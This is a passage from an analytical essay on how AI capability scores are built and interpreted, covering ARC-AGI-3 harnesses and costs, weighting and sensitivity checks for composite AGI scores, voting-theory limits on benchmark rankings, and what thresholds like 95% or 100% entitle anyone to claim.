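The harness has a large effect because these games require the player to remember what it has learned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and cut the oldest parts of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories raised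 GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

The foundation originally decided against custom harnesses on its official leaderboard, and its early tests supported that decision. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A custom harness can contain its designers' solutions to particular games. OpenAI's two settings are general features that it also uses in its own products, so they contain no such solutions. Since September, ARC Prize has reported results both ways.

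The cap also hides how far a model beats the baseline. At its maximum reasoning setting with the adapter, Astra scored 98.6%. It used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Without the cap, the formula would have given it 400% on a level where it needed half the baseline's moves. With the cap, a model that needed a quarter of the baseline's moves on every level would score no higher than one that needed 90%.

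ARC Prize had expected that even after models learned to finish the games, efficiency would still distinguish them from people. Instead, it found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. If that continues, counting moves will add little to a record of which levels a model finished, at least for these models.

### What an average person scores

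The often-repeated figure that the average human tester scored 48% also comes from OpenAI's article on the two settings. OpenAI calls it an estimate based on official records of people playing, but doesn't show the calculation. *momom2's Shortform* estimates an average between 40% and 80%, using the paper's graphs and help from Claude.

A figure near 48% is consistent with a scale on which the median player gets 100%, because that median includes only people who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a level, and five finish it, in 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 moves. The baseline is 20 moves, and the five scores are 115%, 115%, 100%, 44% and 25%, an average of 80%. The five who failed score zero, so the average for all ten is 40%.

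Squaring accounts for only a small part of that shortfall, since the average would be 45% with a plain ratio and the same cap. Most of the difference comes from people who didn't finish. ARC Prize recorded 342 attempts at the public games, and 145 of them (42%) completed every level. For the game bp35, only two of 14 attempts did.

Some of those people could probably have gone further. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid a fixed fee plus $5 for every game completed, so players could earn more by leaving a hard game for an easier one. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had up to 30. The foundation removed sessions in which people rushed through, but the average still partly reflects how willing people were to keep trying.

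The 48% and Astra's scores also come from different sets of games. OpenAI published the 48% beside results for the 25 public games, while Astra's 62.7% comes from 55 semi-private games, which the foundation describes as significantly harder for both people and AI. People would probably have scored below 48% on the harder games, so subtracting 48 from 62.7 probably understates Astra's lead over the average person.

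The choice of baseline can affect scores more than squaring does, because the formula squares any change in the baseline. If the median player needs 20% more moves than the second-best, switching the baseline from the second-best player to the median raises every score below the cap by 44%. ARC Prize reports that the April changes together raised both human and AI scores by only about half a percentage point. The small rise in human scores is surprising, and suggests that the second-best and median players usually needed similar numbers of moves.

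momom2 objects that the rules were chosen to make people look good and AI look bad, and compares the headline result to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives the desired answer. The complaint has some force. At launch, the foundation announced that people could solve 100% of the games and that AI scored below 1%. The first number means that at least two people finished each game. The second is an efficiency score, on which the average tester was nowhere near 100%. A fair comparison would still have shown an enormous gap in March, but not one of 99 points.

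His other objection is that squaring and the heavier weights for later levels make the score informative only near human performance. They can also rank weak systems strangely. A system that finishes all five levels of a game in five times the baseline number of moves gets 4%, while one that matches the baseline on the first level and then fails gets 6.7%, even though most people would say the system that finished understood more of the game.

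The formula is reasonable for its stated purpose of measuring whether a system learns new games about as efficiently as people who succeed at them. But it measures partial progress poorly, so adding it to an AGI score as one more percentage would make that score misleading. A jump from 0.43% to 99.9% in about five months doesn't mean that the ability to learn grew more than two hundredfold.

### What a solved puzzle costs

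Moves cost no money, but the computing used to choose them does. Astra's best run with the adapter cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. On the easier public set, the human cost was about $35 per completed game, including the bonus.

ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, and suggests that this is a closer comparison with AI. But the price of a model covers chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as power, so the comparison still isn't very close. Comparing energy use would require measuring the electricity the servers used.

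A higher reasoning setting does not always cost more. With the standard software, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum reasoning effort and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning switched off. One likely explanation is that a player who doesn't understand the game makes many more moves, each requiring another request to the model.

### Four ways to count resources

An evaluator who wants to include cost can set a budget, divide the score by the cost, combine the two into one number, or report them separately. Two of Astra's runs with the adapter, at the "high" and "max" settings, show how these methods can give conflicting results.

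| Method | High | Max | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 99.9% | 98.6% | high |
| Cost of the run | $18,817 | $17,332 | max |
| Budget of $20,000 | 99.9% | 98.6% | high |
| Budget of $18,000 | over budget | 98.6% | max |
| Points per $1,000 | 5.31 | 5.69 | max |
| Score minus 0.5 points per $1,000 | 90.5 | 89.9 | high |
| Score minus 1 point per $1,000 | 81.1 | 81.3 | max |

The 1.3-point difference is small enough that repeating the test might reverse it. But the example shows that neither setting is better in general, and that which one ranks higher depends on the evaluator's method.

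**A fixed budget**, as in a timed exam, is the most familiar method. Everyone gets the same resources, and the score keeps its usual meaning. However, the choice of limit can favour systems that work well in short bursts. ARC-AGI-3 limits people to 30 minutes a game and AI to five times the human number of moves per level, so only people can run out of time.

Dividing score by cost gives a single number without an explicit exchange rate between the two, which makes the ratio attractive in announcements. But it rewards low cost far too much. A program that scored 1% for $10 would earn 100 points per $1,000, almost 18 times as many as Astra at max.

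To compare EngGPT2 with other models, its developers, Ciarfaglia and colleagues, divide its average score by the amount of training text and, separately, by the number of parameters (the model's internal settings) active when it produces an answer. The first ratio is a rough measure of how many examples a model needs to learn, and the second of how much computing each answer takes.

EngGPT2 was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The 76% average from the larger comparison group gives EngGPT2 about 30 points per trillion tokens. A model with a perfect score trained on 15 trillion tokens would get less than seven. No model trained on more than about 3.3 trillion tokens could beat EngGPT2 on this measure, even with a perfect score, so the choice of measure decided most of the comparison before anyone ran a test.

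**A blended score** makes the exchange rate between capability and other measures explicit. Dynascore, which the benchmarking platform Dynabench introduced in 2021, converts speed, memory use, fairness and robustness into units of performance and adds them up with weights that users can change. In the Astra example, the ranking changes when $1,000 is worth about 0.88 points. Anyone who knows how many points $1,000 is worth to them can use the score to choose a model. For a definition of AGI, however, nobody has a good reason to value $1,000 at 0.5 points rather than 1, and the result would change with every price cut.

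**Separate axes** for score and cost avoid the need for an exchange rate. The evaluator looks for the frontier, the set of systems for which no other system is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. ARC Prize publishes such a chart. Astra's 12 runs cover six reasoning settings and two harnesses, and only the two runs in the table are on the frontier. The other ten cost more than max and scored lower, so an evaluator can reject them without deciding what a point is worth.

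The disadvantage is that a frontier often has no single winner, and which models are on it depends on the resource being compared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task in simulations of response time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, so Astra was better on both score and time. On Artificial Analysis's general index, according to Live Science, both models scored 61, but Astra cost about 75% more per task even though it produced about 10% fewer output tokens. When score is plotted against cost, GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore on the frontier and Astra isn't.

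## Testing whether the result survives other reasonable choices

Most steps in building a score involve choices that other people could reasonably make differently. To find out how much these choices matter, the builder can recalculate the score with the alternatives and publish the results beside the original. The OECD handbook makes this the seventh of its ten steps. *Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to composite indicators, distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which estimates how far the scores and rankings could move, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the assumptions that move them most.

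### Changing the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10% but write that "more discretionary weighting schemes could be reasonable". Suppose a reader would accept any weight from 5% to 15%. Nobody has to try every combination to find the range. The total is highest when the system's five best domains get 15% each and the other five get 5%, and lowest the other way round. GPT-5's five best results add up to 420 and its other five to 150, so

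highest score = 0.15 × 420 + 0.05 × 150 = 70.5%

lowest score = 0.05 × 420 + 0.15 × 150 = 43.5%

The same calculation gives GPT-4 a range from 15.5% to 38.5%.

The range of possible scores widens as the weights are allowed to vary more. For GPT-5, each extra percentage point that the weights can move above or below 10% lowers the minimum score by 2.7 points and raises the maximum by the same amount. Weights from 8% to 12% would give scores from 51.6% to 62.4%, and weights from 0% to 20% would give scores from 30% to 84%.

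Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, assume that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component. Such an agreement is easier to reach than one on exact weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, start from the builder's own weights and let the range depend on how much confidence they deserve:

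weights tested = (1 − ε) × builder's weights + ε × any other weights

Here ε (epsilon) is the degree of doubt about the weights, from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.1, a tenth of the weight is in doubt, and GPT-5 scores between 51.3% and 61.3%. That tenth of the weight could go entirely to long-term memory storage, where the model scores 0%, or entirely to mathematics, where it scores 100%.

The range from 43.5% to 70.5% is set by the worst cases. If a computer draws each weight at random between 5% and 15% and rescales the ten to add up to 100%, about 95% of GPT-5's totals fall between 51% and 63%. A claim that is supposed to hold under every permitted set of weights still has to hold across the wider range.

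But real disagreements about weights aren't random. Reynolds's example weights all lie between 6% and 14%, yet they give GPT-5 a score of 63.9%, slightly outside the 95% range, because they are higher for the domains where it is strong. His range for λ, from 0.6 to 0.9, covers only the disagreement over how much human test data should count.

### Dropping domains and changing the rule

If all domains have equal weight, the effect of dropping one is

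new score = old score + (old score − dropped result) / (n − 1)

where n is the original number of domains. GPT-5 falls to 52% without mathematics, or without reading and writing, and rises to 63% without memory storage. Dropping hearing changes its total by only a third of a point, because its result there, 60%, is close to its average. This check therefore finds the domains that matter to the total, which may not be the ones that matter most to intelligence.

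The table compares these checks with several other rules of combination.

| Check | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | 27% | 57% | 30 |
| Each weight from 5% to 15% | 15.5–38.5% | 43.5–70.5% | 18–42 |
| Any one domain dropped | 21–30% | 52–63% | 26–33 |
| Any two domains dropped | 16–34% | 46–67.5% | 21–37.5 |
| Median of the ten domains | 25% | 50% | 25 |
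| Geometric mean, floor constant of 5% | 17.6% | 45.3% | 27.7 |
| Geometric mean, floor constant of one millionth | 0.2% | 15.3% | 15.1 |
| Coherence score from *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* | 7% | 23% | 16 |

For GPT-5, the method of combining domain scores can matter more than the weights, mainly because the model scores zero in memory storage. The lead in the second row varies less than the two models' ranges might suggest, because each comparison uses the same weights for both models.

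Changing one thing at a time also understates the range. If a tester drops any one domain and then lets each remaining weight change by up to 50% in either direction, GPT-5 scores between 41% and 75%. A published range should come with a statement of what the builder varied. "57%, or 43.5% to 70.5% with weights from 5% to 15%" is far more informative than "57%, plus or minus 13.5", which readers could easily mistake for a measurement error.

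### Why GPT-5 stays ahead of GPT-4

Changing the domain weights can't put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 equals or beats it in all ten domains, a relationship called dominance. Their possible scores do overlap. With weights from 0% to 20%, GPT-4 could score up to 50% and GPT-5 as little as 30%, but only under different sets of weights. GPT-5 also equals or beats GPT-4 in all 47 parts inside the domains, so changing the weights there can't put GPT-4 ahead either. The order also holds under any other rule in which a better result in a domain never lowers the total.

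The other model no longer dominates GPT-4 if a builder adds a domain in which GPT-4 scores higher. But their order in the equal-weight average would be hard to reverse, because GPT-4 would have to score 100% in three new domains, and the other model 0%, just to tie.

When two systems are closely matched, neither is likely to beat the other in all ten domains. If each domain were a separate coin toss, the chance that one or the other would win all ten would be 1 in 512. A complete win is much more likely between models from different generations, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, than between two rivals released in the same month.

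An invented pair with crossing strengths shows what happens without dominance.

| | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 90% | 60% | A |
| Mathematics | 80% | 60% | A |
| Memory | 30% | 70% | B |
| **Equal weights** | 66.7% | 63.3% | **A** |
| **Memory 40%, the others 30% each** | 63% | 64% | **B** |
| **Mathematics dropped** | 60% | 65% | **B** |
| **Memory dropped** | 85% | 60% | **A** |
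| **Geometric mean** | 60% | 63% | **B** |

A leads by 3.3 points under equal weights, but raising memory's weight from 33% to 39% is enough to put B ahead. In terms of Foster and colleagues' model, A keeps its lead only while ε is below

A's lead / (A's lead + B's largest advantage) = 3.3 / (3.3 + 40) = 0.077

So anyone with more than about 8% doubt about the weights can't be sure which system is better. GPT-4 doesn't beat GPT-5 in any domain, so their order holds however much someone doubts the weights. In an earlier version of the paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) found both kinds of pair in the Human Development Index. Changes in weights could never alter some country rankings, while others were quite fragile.

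The published profiles therefore give much stronger support to the claim that GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 than to the claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI.

### Tests as voters

Voting theory explains why some rankings of models are easy to change. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats each model as a candidate and each test as a voter that ranks the candidates. The benchmark's rule for combining these rankings then produces the result.

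Their version of Arrow's theorem shows that, for three or more tests and models, no method based only on rankings can satisfy four conditions together. No single test may always decide the result. A model that beats another on every test must rank above it, as under dominance. The order of two models must not depend on which other models are compared. The method must work for every possible set of rankings.

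The third condition is the one that popular ranking methods break. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests:

| Number of tests | Ranking of three models | Ranking after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

One paper's method counts how often each model beats another on a test. Among three models, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each, and model 3 has 7. When model 4 is added, it loses to model 2 on all nine tests but to model 1 on only six. Model 2 then has 19 wins and model 1 has 16 (the paper prints 17, but its rankings give 16). Model 2 takes the lead even though each test ranks models 1, 2 and 3 in the same order as before.

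Comparing the models in pairs, by which one does better on more tests, would produce a cycle with no overall winner. Model 1 beats model 2 on six of the nine tests, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

An ordinary average of scores on a fixed scale avoids both problems. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Vote'n'Rank* using GLUE, an older set of language tests with 30 systems on its leaderboard. They started with two random systems and added the others one at a time. Newcomers changed the order about eight times on average under the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, and never under the ordinary average.

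When Rofin and colleagues replaced the average with voting rules on GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places in the ranking against machines. Two of the rules, which give extra credit for first places, put people second overall because people had the best results on several tests.

### Variety makes a ranking less stable

Changing the weights can still change an average. Zhang and Hardt tested this by imagining that some of a test's correct answers were replaced with random ones. If half the answers to a two-option test were replaced this way, models that had scored 90% and 70% would score about 70% and 60%. They would keep their order on that test, but the gap between them would halve, which is equivalent to halving the test's weight in the average.

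Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes of this kind that would alter each ranking most, and compared how much the ranking changed with how much the tests disagreed. They call this disagreement diversity and measure it from 0 (all tests rank the models identically) to 1 (the rankings look random). SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, had a diversity of 0.13, and the changes they found reversed the order of 12% of its pairs of models. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and they could reverse 54% of its pairs.

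Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of model pairs that switched order and at 0.77 with the largest change in any one model's rank. The charts also include artificial benchmarks, such as one with identical tests and one with random results, which lie at the two extremes and probably strengthen the correlations. For 11 benchmarks that use only rankings, Zhang and Hardt added weak models instead of changing the weights, and the correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50.

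They allowed much larger changes in weight than the 5% to 15% range, cutting a test's influence to a hundredth or less. But on the Open LLM Leaderboard, cutting a test's influence by no more than half was enough to move one of the top 100 models about 45 places. Benchmark builders can run the same checks with *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a free software package based on this research.

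Zhang and Hardt call these changes irrelevant, which is fair if the original weights were arbitrary. But someone who chose the weights for good reasons could object that halving one changes what the score measures.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each scores higher than the other on at least one test. A score meant to measure the breadth of intelligence has to include tests of very different abilities, so its builder should expect closely ranked models to change places when the weights change. Removing every test that ranks the models differently from the others would make the ranking stable, but the score would then measure a much narrower ability.

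### When tests can agree on an order

Real test results can produce the sets of rankings that lead to cycles. Gordienko and colleagues' *Beyond Arrow* treats different measures of a model's performance on one subject, such as accuracy, response time and length of output, as voters. It uses results for 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test. The researchers searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles in 51 of the subjects.

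They also identify three patterns that rule out cycles. In the first, the models can be arranged along a line, as described earlier. In the second, every set of models contains a group that each measure ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest. In the third, any two measures order at most one pair of models differently. The first two patterns guarantee that there are no cycles only when the number of measures is odd, because an even number can split equally.

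They tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 46.5% of them, at least one pattern held across all 57 subjects. The patterns are sufficient but not necessary, and head-to-head votes often gave a consistent order without them:

| Three measures used | Share of cases with a consistent order |
|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

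This is another reason to keep cost and speed out of a capability score. Different measures of accuracy nearly agree, but faster models are often less accurate.

If none of the patterns holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the head-to-head results directly. If those contain a cycle, they recommend looking for one model that beats every other. If there isn't one, they look for a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, a collection of machine learning tasks, 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

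A cycle needs at least three systems, so nobody can yet run this procedure usefully on the two published AGI profiles.

### Training for a few tests

A developer can also change the result on purpose, by training a model on the tests. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compare this to bribing voters. For each model on a leaderboard, they calculated the smallest number of tests its developer would have to train on to bring it to first place. They assumed that training would raise the model's score to 100% on the chosen tests and leave everything else unchanged.

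They did this for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and for 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, comparing four rules. A model's mean win rate is the share of models it equals or beats on each test, averaged over the tests. Under pairwise majority, a model has to do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tests. The table gives the median number of tests needed, first for all models and then for the quarter with the highest average scores.

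| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 of 57 | 6.5 | 13 of 24 | 9 |
| Median | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

On MMLU, the arithmetic mean was clearly the easiest to manipulate. A typical model needed 28% of the subjects under the mean, compared with 78% under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the median and pairwise majority were slightly easier to manipulate than the mean.

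The mean is vulnerable because one very large gain can outweigh many small deficits. If every model scores 20% on a hard test, a model trained to score 100% gains 80 points there, enough to offset a four-point deficit on each of 20 other tests. Under the mean win rate it would get the same credit for beating its rivals by one point. For the mean, the best strategy is simply to start with the tests that leave the most room for improvement and continue until

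total gain ≥ number of tests × deficit in the average

On the AGI profiles, GPT-4 averages 30 points less than GPT-5 across the ten domains, so its domain scores would have to rise by a total of 300 points to catch up. Full marks in three of the four domains where it scored zero would bring it level with GPT-5, at 57%.

Part of the difference between the rules reflects how much room the models had to improve. When Gordienko and colleagues adjusted for this, the mean win rate was still the most robust rule, and the mean came second, ahead of the median and pairwise majority. They also proved that, under the mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on can become extremely hard as the number of tests grows. This difficulty offers little protection at the size of real benchmarks, where all their calculations took about two hours on a laptop.

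They acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer. Leaked test questions may raise a score only partly, and training on them can make a model worse at other things. In those cases, a developer would need more tests than the table shows. Training might also help with related tests that the developer didn't choose, and then fewer would be enough. Rephrasing questions or using similar ones, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, would make this kind of cheating harder under any rule.

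The mean win rate has serious drawbacks of its own. It depends on which models are compared, and a tiny difference in scores can count as a full win. HELM, Stanford's collection of language model tests, originally used it because the tests had different units, but its developers switched to mean scores for a 2025 version, citing both drawbacks. The first drawback makes the mean win rate unsuitable as an AGI score. GPT-5 would have a mean win rate of 100% in a comparison with GPT-4 alone, despite having no long-term memory storage.

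### Rankings and fixed thresholds

Arrow's theorem, cycles and the trade-off between diversity and stability all concern how systems rank against each other. They don't affect whether one system has reached a fixed AGI threshold, because that doesn't depend on other systems. Dominance doesn't show that a system has reached the threshold either, since a system can outscore every other system in every domain and still be far below it.

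A check designed for rankings can miss a change in scores. Benchmark builders often drop tests to save money. BIG-bench Lite, for example, keeps 24 of more than 200. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the smaller set should preserve how often each model finishes at or above each place in the ranking. With an allowed error of 4 percentage points, a model that came first on 20 of 100 tests would have to come first on 16% to 24% of those that remain. But if the builder happened to keep the easier tests, every model's score could rise while its places stayed the same.

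The choice of domains, weights and rule can affect whether a system passes a threshold. With weights from 5% to 15%, GPT-5 would pass any threshold up to 43.5% and fail any above 70.5%, but between those figures the result depends on the weights. A system with zero for memory storage and full marks in everything else could score anywhere from 85% to 95%. If the threshold were 90%, whoever chose the weight on storage would in effect be deciding whether a system that can't remember anything new counts as AGI.

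Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by setting their threshold at 100%. If every weight is positive and no domain score can exceed 100%, a weighted average reaches 100% only when every domain does. The same is true of the geometric mean and the other generalised means. The weights and the type of average therefore affect how far a system appears to be from the threshold, but not whether it reaches it. Dropping a domain or lowering a pass mark could still change whether a system reaches the threshold.

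Targeted training can affect whether a model reaches a threshold, as well as how it ranks. With full marks in memory storage, speed and one of the three domains where it scored 40%, GPT-5 would rise from 57% to exactly 80%. To reach 100%, it would need full marks in all eight domains where it fell short.

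## Deciding what the number entitles anyone to say

After a score is calculated, someone still has to decide what to conclude from it. Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at 100%, which a system reaches only by solving every task on their list. But people, including one of the framework's authors, also draw conclusions from lower scores.

### A forecast with a lower bar

In October 2025, Adam Khoja wrote in AI Frontiers that there was a 50% chance a company would publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and his collaborators expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought long-term memory storage would take a breakthrough about as big as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. They used the forecast to argue that AGI could be much less than a decade away, but didn't explain why they chose 95% when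 the definition requires 100%.

A system can score 95% by getting full marks in nine domains and 50% in the tenth. Khoja's wording is slightly stricter. It requires a score above 95%, which means at least 96% because the framework awards whole points. A system could still lose all four points the framework gives for avoiding hallucinations, so a model that invented answers to a tenth of the factual questions could pass. So could one that remembered stories but couldn't learn a user's standing preferences, since new associations in long-term memory are also worth four points.

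With equal weights, any threshold on the total also sets a minimum for each domain:

lowest possible domain result = 100 − n × (100 − threshold)

Here n is the number of domains. With ten domains, a threshold of 95% guarantees a score of at least 50% in each, while a threshold of 90% guarantees no minimum in any one domain. Khoja's threshold would therefore exclude a system with no memory storage, which could score at most 90%. With 20 domains, a system that scored zero in one domain could still reach 95%.

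A forecast can sensibly use a threshold below 100%, because grading by hand is imprecise and one strict listener could otherwise withhold the verdict over a slightly robotic voice. But anyone who quotes Khoja as giving a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 has changed the paper's definition, and the last four points could take the longest to gain.

### Totals, minimums, levels and profiles

An evaluator can require a minimum result in every domain instead of setting a threshold on the total. The table compares the two rules, using 80% as an example minimum.

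| System | Total | Lowest domain | Total of at least 95% | At least 80% in every domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks, except 50% in memory storage | 95% | 50% | passes | fails |
| 90% in every domain | 90% | 90% | fails | passes |
| Full marks, except no memory storage | 90% | 0% | fails | fails |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | fails | fails |

A minimum suits people who think a weak ability holds back all the others. Khoja and his collaborators write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. That view fits a minimum better than it fits their own threshold on the total.

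Requiring a minimum score in every domain also makes the domain weights irrelevant to the verdict, but the list of domains matters more because failing any one of them disqualifies a system. A deaf system could never qualify, whether or not hearing is essential to general intelligence, and adding a domain can only make the standard harder to meet. The weights within each domain still affect the verdict. For example, a system needs the four points for avoiding hallucinations to reach 80% in memory retrieval, but it can reach 80% in hearing with no sense of rhythm or musical judgement.

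Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a different scheme in 2023, called *Levels of AGI*. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, they rated depth of performance as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman, and rated breadth and autonomy separately. They placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI" and reserved "Competent AGI" for the stage closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

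Levels make partial progress visible and make any single threshold matter somewhat less. But they also create several thresholds to argue about, and a company whose model reaches only the lowest level can truthfully use the word AGI. The consultancy Forrester gave a similar kind of verdict on GPT-6 Astra, using criteria it had written in August 2025. Its headline, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, includes both the announcement and the qualification, but other people may repeat only the announcement.

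The remaining option is to publish a profile with no total, as DeepMind's later protocol does. This discards the least information. A government or company that needs a yes-or-no answer will still have to apply some rule to the profile, and may do so without publishing the rule.

### Whether every AGI has to pass

Critics of the ten-domain definition have asked what a score of 100% establishes. If every AGI must score 100%, a system that scores lower isn't one. But if scoring 100% is sufficient and not necessary, a system that scores lower, such as GPT-5, might still be an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that 100% "signifies AGI", which fits both readings. But they also treat GPT-5's 57% as a measure of the gap remaining before AGI, which assumes that every AGI must score 100%.

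The stronger reading is harder to defend. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, an animal called a tine is about as clever as a wolf, but four or five of them can exchange thoughts by sound and become one intelligent person. Critics imagine an AI built the same way, from parts that are intelligent only together. A grader who switched off some of the parts before the test would fail a system that could think as well as a person when whole.

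They believe the framework does something like this when it bars external tools from its memory tests. The rule can lower a score by many points. If an outside memory had earned GPT-5 all ten points for storage, and internet search had earned it the four points for avoiding hallucinations, its score would have been 71%.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already defended the rule in their paper, dismissing such tools as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. They warn that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

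The critics answer that the framework is inconsistent. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which arguably uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in an automatic mode where it could do this, and they counted the points it earned. Expense doesn't distinguish a workaround from an ability either, because training a language model is also enormously expensive.

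The critics are right about expense. The paper's better argument is that workarounds fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience, but an evaluator could test for that directly. If the storage test lasted several weeks and allowed every tool that comes with the system, a brittle workaround would fail even without a rule against it, and a workaround that passed would be hard to dismiss.

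ARC Prize treats its two sets of ARC-AGI-3 results for Astra as answers to different questions, so it does not have to choose between them. Results from its standard software compare models under the same minimal conditions, while results from a developer's own adapter show what a model can do with the memory features designed for it. In a further experiment, Astra could also run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrols. ARC Prize counts this result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Evaluators could likewise publish AGI scores with and without tools, provided they stated which score their threshold applied to.

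### What an average can support

Reynolds proposed unequal weights for the ten domains in 2025. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026), Reynolds examines the conclusions that people draw from a total and separates three questions.

Commensurability is whether the components share a scale. Converting a legal test and a mathematics test to a range from 0 to 1 doesn't make a gain of 0.05 the same amount of improvement on both. Compensability is whether success on one component may make up for failure on another, which depends on what the score is for. Projectibility is whether the result supports a claim about cases outside the test. A total can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For instance, it might predict some outcome accurately even though its components have no common unit.

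A hypothetical law firm shows why the purpose matters. The firm wants an AI system to draft research memos, which its lawyers then check. It will accept the system for a type of request only if none of the checked memos contains a citation that leads nowhere and the firm can be confident that fewer than 3% are defective. On requests about termination clauses, one memo in 200 is defective and every citation works, so the system passes. On requests about notice periods, 18 in 200 are defective and two citations lead nowhere, so it fails. The combined defect rate of 4.75% matches neither type of request, and a manager who saw only that figure would reject the system even for termination clauses, where it met the standard.

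Two sound results can also fail to support a conclusion drawn from both. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in another system's drafts. Together, these results don't show that the finished memos are reliable, because neither study measured omissions. If the second system overlooks a decisive case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the memos will be wrong.

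Reynolds describes three sets of 100 test items to show what an average hides. An evaluator scores each item twice, the second time under altered conditions. Each set's average is the same both times.

- In set A, no item changes.
- In set B, 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20.
- In set C, no item changes, but ten of them have an expected loss of 0.80 both times, on a scale where 1 is the worst.

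Someone who sees only the average can't tell which set produced it. Publishing the average size of the changes, which is 0.20 for B, would identify B, but A and C would still look identical. A system can be perfectly stable because it keeps making the same serious mistakes.

Set B has a counterpart in real data. Reynolds cites 32 comparisons in which other researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The median change in the overall score was about 0.7 percentage points, while the median figure for how far individual items moved was 6.8 points. For set C, he simulated data in which the worst tenth of items had a true expected loss of 0.80 and never changed. He estimated that the worst items had deteriorated by close to zero and that their loss was 0.79. Both estimates were accurate, so an evaluator has to publish both kinds of figure. The simulation doesn't show how often such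 cases occur in practice.

An AGI score is an average of the same kind. If a model gained two points in vision and lost two in hearing after an update, its total wouldn't change. The profile of domain scores would show those changes, but it wouldn't show offsetting changes in two tests within the same domain.

Reynolds also questions whether passing tests in many domains shows general ability. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may be generally capable, or it may do well only on short tasks with familiar formats and fixed inputs. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations. The evaluator has to change the condition that the model is suspected of relying on, for instance by making the tasks much longer.

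Tests designed for people can mislead when given to language models, even when they give fairly consistent results. Reynolds cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological questionnaires and then observed how the models behaved on matching tasks. For sexism and racism, the ranking by questionnaire ran opposite to the ranking by behaviour. Those questionnaires measure attitudes, so the result doesn't show that tests of memory or reasoning have the same fault, but it is a reason to check whether they do.

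By these standards, GPT-5's 57% is a valid description of the points it earned under published rules. Only two systems have been graded so far, which is too few to establish whether the score predicts anything else.

### An audit of the definitions

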